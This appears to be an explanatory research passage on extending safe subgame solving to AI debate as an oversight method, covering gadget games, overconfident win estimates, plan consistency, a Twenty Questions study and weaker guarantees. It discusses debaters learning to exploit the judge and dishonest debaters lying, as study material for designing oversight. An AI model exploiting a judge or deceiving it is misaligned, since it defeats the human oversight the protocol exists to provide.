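The judge could also turn fines into transfers, taking points from a debater who exceeds a word limit and giving them to the opponent. Kubíček and colleagues use rewards of this kind in training. They subtract a penalty from each player's reward for straying from the reference strategy and add it to the other player's, so the payoffs still sum to zero.

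The simplest way to stop the judge from becoming a third player is to keep the judge fixed, as Kenton and colleagues did.

### Everything the players might know

The theorem covers subgames that begin at a public state. In a debate, the transcript so far defines the public state, which includes everything either debater might privately know or have thought. If nothing relevant is private, Bob doesn't need a gadget game.

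With private knowledge, the set can be impossible to list. In the example Alice has one of two secrets, but a real proof might have forty steps with a flaw in any of them, or several flaws, or one that Alice only suspects. A program could sample the possibilities with a belief model, as Kubíček and colleagues do in Battleship. That model gives more weight to secrets that would have made the opponent's moves unlikely, and with text this correction can become extreme. Suppose Alice's statement is 100 tokens (pieces of words) long, and each token is 10% less likely under one secret than under another. Each sample of the first secret then has to count about 38,000 times as much as a sample of the second, so a few samples could dominate the result.

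Bob could instead consider only the possibilities that fit what he knows, and assume that he would follow his training in all other cases. Zhang and Sandholm used a game with a hundred secret numbers to prove that this can be unsafe, and a close parallel exists in debate. Suppose Bob's training makes him challenge the first of two lemmas slightly too often, and he privately reads one of 100 textbooks before each debate. If he makes up for the imbalance whichever book he has read, he will always challenge the second lemma.

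One of their remedies is to save each result for later games, which here would mean training a language model between debates. Training on one case could then make the model weaker in others, as happened in Kubíček and colleagues' early tests. Bob could also reason in only a limited share of debates, chosen at random in advance.

Showing the debaters each other's chains of thought might reduce how much is hidden, but a model's written reasoning may not include all the information the model has.

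### What the opponent could have earned

The theorem requires knowing, for each of Alice's possible secrets, the most she could earn against the trained Bob. The easiest way to get these values would be to ask the debating model how likely each side is to win, but its answers may be unreliable. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) recorded models' confidence in 240 debates. In 61.7% of them, each side finished more than 50% confident that it had won, and in 32.5% each was more than 75% confident. In debates where the models were reminded that their chance of winning was 50%, the two sides never both exceeded 75%.

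In a zero-sum debate, an overconfident Bob underestimates Alice's values. Suppose he thinks pressing on is worth −1 to her whichever secret she holds. By his calculation, she has no reason to opt out, and every plan in which he never concedes is a solution, including always challenging Lemma 1. Overestimates are also dangerous. If Bob sets her value at 1 instead of 0.5 when Lemma 2 is flawed, always challenging Lemma 1 stays within both limits.

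Maxmargin solving is less sensitive to these errors because its solution depends only on the differences between the limits. If Bob is equally overconfident about both secrets, the errors cancel, and his exploitability is 0.375, the same as with correct values. If he gets only the value for Lemma 2 wrong, by 0.5, his exploitability rises to 0.5 and reasoning gains him nothing. If the limits are instead estimates of what Alice could earn in the best attainable solution, Brown and Sandholm's $2\Delta$ bound applies. In a debate where all statements are public, errors of up to 10 percentage points in estimating Alice's chance of winning could then lower Bob's chance by up to 20 points compared with that solution.

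Simulated debates could provide better values, but estimating a win rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 10,000 debates for each secret. Even then, the estimate will be too low if the simulated Alice doesn't find her best arguments.

The simulation also needs a model of the judge, and the debaters may have learned that model from fallible verdicts. In ordinary online learning, a learner's error rate can approach the share of corrupted feedback. Lechner and colleagues showed that in some debate problems the error rate stays well above that share, however long the debaters learn.

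### Finishing the calculation

Safety also depends on solving the gadget game to equilibrium. When Kubíček and colleagues used their gadget method in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network started out random and had to learn when the opponent would opt out. It then settled slightly above the blueprint's. A program that stopped early would have been less exploitable if it had played the blueprint without searching.

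There is no proof that a chain of thought converges to anything. Bob might find a weakness in Alice's argument, run out of time before considering her best reply, and make a worse statement than he would have made without thinking.

A program could avoid this by using the language model to write statements and a standard solver to choose among them. With 20 possible statements and 20 replies to each, the judge would have to score 400 short debates. A solver could then find the equilibrium of this small game almost exactly. The remaining errors would come from the judge's scores and from statements and replies that the model never wrote.

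### Keeping to a plan

To be safe, a program must carry results forward from one search to the next. DeepStack and the program by Kubíček and colleagues both do this, but a debater that reasons from scratch at every turn does not.

Suppose Bob can open with an ambitious or a modest objection, then follow up with a calculation or a summary. The ambitious objection wins 70% of debates if he follows it with the calculation, but only 30% with the summary. The modest objection wins 55% with the summary. Bob opens with the ambitious objection because he intends to give the calculation, but in his second turn he no longer has access to that reasoning and writes the summary. Each move is part of a sensible plan, but the combination wins only 30% of debates.

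This can happen if a system deletes a debater's reasoning after each turn. Deleting it also breaks another condition of the theorem, that players never forget what they have seen or done. The system could let Bob keep private notes on what he intends to say next and how much Alice can earn if he does. At later turns he could change his plan only if the new one also kept Alice from earning more than the amounts he had noted.

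### Arguments nobody trained on

A poker opponent can choose among at most about 20,000 bet sizes. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{600}$ sequences of 150 words. Most are nonsense, but training can cover only a tiny share of the rest.

Bob could treat an unfamiliar argument the way nested solving treats an unfamiliar bet. But that method works well only if the blueprint already includes a nearly optimal move, and there is less reason to expect that of arguments than of bets. A bet of 12,000 chips has similar effects to bets of 10,000 and 15,000, whereas changing one word can make a valid argument invalid.

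Kenton and colleagues' experience suggests the problem is serious. They think training with debate will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict what debaters can say. In their experiments a word limit prevented this, but it also kept critics from explaining some points clearly enough, even when more words might have helped the judge. Restricting the moves makes it easier for a guarantee to cover them, but may exclude the statement an honest debater needs.

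### Safe search in Twenty Questions

No published proof or experiment appears to extend safe subgame solving to AI debate. The closest work with language models, *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), treats Twenty Questions as a zero-sum game. An opponent secretly picks an item, and the questioner tries to identify it with as few yes-or-no questions as possible.

The best way to ask questions can be random. Suppose an opponent chooses one of three items, and each of three questions singles out a different item. A questioner who always uses the same order needs two questions in the worst case, while one who picks the first question at random needs 5/3 on average, whichever item the opponent chose.

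Before each turn, a language model proposes three questions and sorts the remaining items by their answers. The program looks three questions ahead, then uses the number of items left to estimate how many more questions it will need. It solves this small game with CFR, letting the opponent pick again from the remaining items, which is a simple form of Maxmargin's gadget. The estimate is the same for every remaining item, so the limits cancel and the program doesn't need separate ones.

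The table gives the number of questions that each method needed for its hardest item, using GPT-4.1.

| Items | Game of Thought | Search assuming all items are equally likely | Asking the model for a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The opponent makes only one choice, so the researchers could test every item and measure the worst case almost directly. No debate experiment has done this. The game also avoids most of the difficulties above, because the opponent cannot lie, the possible secrets fit on a list, and the theory assumes that the language model never gives a wrong answer about an item.

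Coverage was still a problem. In one test, a single breed counted 100 times as much as the others, so the best opening was to ask about that breed. When the researchers left this question out of the candidates, results were much worse. Cui and colleagues' theorem also concerns safety relative to the program's value estimates, so it does not guarantee that search will do at least as well as the model without search.

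### Three weaker guarantees

A developer who cannot meet all the conditions of the full guarantee might settle for less:

| Guarantee | What it promises | What has to be estimated | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the trained debater | Reasoning can increase losses only by a limited factor | The probability of each statement with and without reasoning | Limits improvement as well as harm |
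| Check each statement and fall back | The debater uses a new statement only if it passes a test | The opponent's best payoff before and after the change | Many simulated replies at every turn |
| Protect only the honest side | A debater with the right answer wins by following the protocol | How sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the argument | Many repetitions, and some true claims are excluded |

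Bounding a strategy's distance from a fixed strategy limits how much exploitability can rise, but the bound of Kubíček and colleagues assumes that the program solves the whole game at once. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ between a new policy $\pi$ and a safe policy $\pi_0$ at some number $\beta$ for every action $a$. To respect the cap, the program randomly rejects some of the actions that the new policy proposes. Data from the safe policy determine how high $\beta$ can be before the risk exceeds what the user will tolerate. The method works for language models, and one of the paper's tests was on medical question answering.

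Their guarantee covers average risk in a stable environment, which a debate against an adaptive opponent is not. But the cap also implies a cruder bound that holds against any opponent. If reasoning makes every sequence of Bob's statements at most $\beta$ times as likely as before, whatever his opponent says, then every way of losing is at most $\beta$ times as likely too, so

$$P(\text{loss with reasoning})\le\beta\,P(\text{loss without reasoning})$$

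This requires neither zero-sum payoffs nor a gadget game. If the trained Bob loses at most half his debates against any opponent and $\beta$ is 1.1, he will lose at most 55% when he reasons. But caps on separate statements multiply, so a cap of 1.2 on each of three statements allows a factor of about 1.7, which would raise the limit from 50% to 86%.

Choosing the best of $N$ drafts satisfies such a cap automatically, because it multiplies the probability of any draft by at most $N$. With two drafts for each of three speeches, the factor for the whole debate is at most $2^3 = 8$. A bound this loose is useful if the debater almost never loses, but meaningless if it loses half the time. The cap is harder to enforce when the debater writes a chain of thought, because the probability of a statement is then a sum over all the thoughts that could have led to it.

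**Checking and falling back.** Bob could compare his new plan with his trained one and keep the new plan only if Alice can gain no more against it than against the trained one. In the two-lemma example, he would reject always challenging Lemma 1, because it raises Alice's payoff from 0.5 to 1 when Lemma 2 is flawed.

The result depends on which Alice Bob tests the change against. If she keeps her old habits, the same change raises his average payoff from −0.2 to 0.2 in debates where she presses on, so he would accept it. Li and Huang's certificate avoids this problem by calculating each opponent's exact best response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) also uses exact certificates, to control how far a player may depart from a safe strategy when exploiting an opponent, but it works only with games small enough to solve.

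Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a debate, and sampled replies may miss it. If a model writes the most damaging reply once in 100 attempts, finding it with 95% probability takes about 300 samples. A check that misses this reply will approve a harmful statement. Small permitted losses also add up, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points per statement allows a total loss of 6 points over three statements.

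Two methods for language models include a fallback but don't deal with an opponent who responds. *Safety Game* (2025) has the program choose among several candidate replies, randomizing between them if necessary. It maximizes helpfulness while penalizing risk above a fixed budget, both measured relative to a fallback reply. Suppose one candidate is 0.6 points more helpful than the fallback but adds 0.2 to the risk, and the budget allows only 0.05. With a large enough penalty, the program uses that candidate a quarter of the time. The helpfulness and risk scores are uncertain, and the safety guarantee holds only if their errors stay within a known bound.

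*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses refusal as a fallback in training. An attacker writes prompts and a defender responds. Since refusing always earns the defender 0, its response to any prompt at equilibrium must earn at least 0, which the paper's theorem counts as safe. The defender, who is the protected player, can opt out by refusing, whereas in a gadget game the opponent can opt out. The theorem applies only at a Nash equilibrium, so it gives no guarantee for a defender that has not reached one.

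A safety guarantee may only need to protect the honest debater, since a developer may not mind if reasoning makes a dishonest one easier to beat. The protocol of Li and colleagues comes closest to providing this, because its honest strategy works against any opponent if the argument is stable and the judge is right about the final claims.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the argument's structure. If a conclusion holds only when all ten supporting claims are true, one error overturns it, and the sensitivity $\rho$ is 10. Over three rounds, Bob then has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a false answer, and catching it 99% of the time takes about 4,600 repetitions. In the earlier example of a majority among 99 papers, where $\rho$ was 4, about 290 were enough. With ten claims that must all be true, the protocol takes at least as much work as checking all 1,000 final claims.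 The debaters and the judge must also agree in advance on how the smaller claims settle the larger one, and a person must be able to check that this inference is valid.

The guarantee applies only while the honest debater follows the protocol, and reasoning can lead him to depart from it. Bob, the honest debater, is supposed to choose which papers to check at random. If he notices that Alice's false claims have usually been about one journal and checks only papers from that journal, she can lie about the others. This is the same mistake as always challenging Lemma 1. He can safely use reasoning to calculate the required probabilities or examine the paper he has drawn, but not to choose which paper to draw.

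*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a way to check whether training has worked. At equilibrium, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't produce stable arguments from claims she can answer. If she can produce them, she gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$, which is 90% when the error parameter $\epsilon$ is 0.02. Developers could monitor the same payoff when the debaters reason for longer. But a high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is responding almost as well as he can, since Alice could also get it by exploiting a weak opponent.
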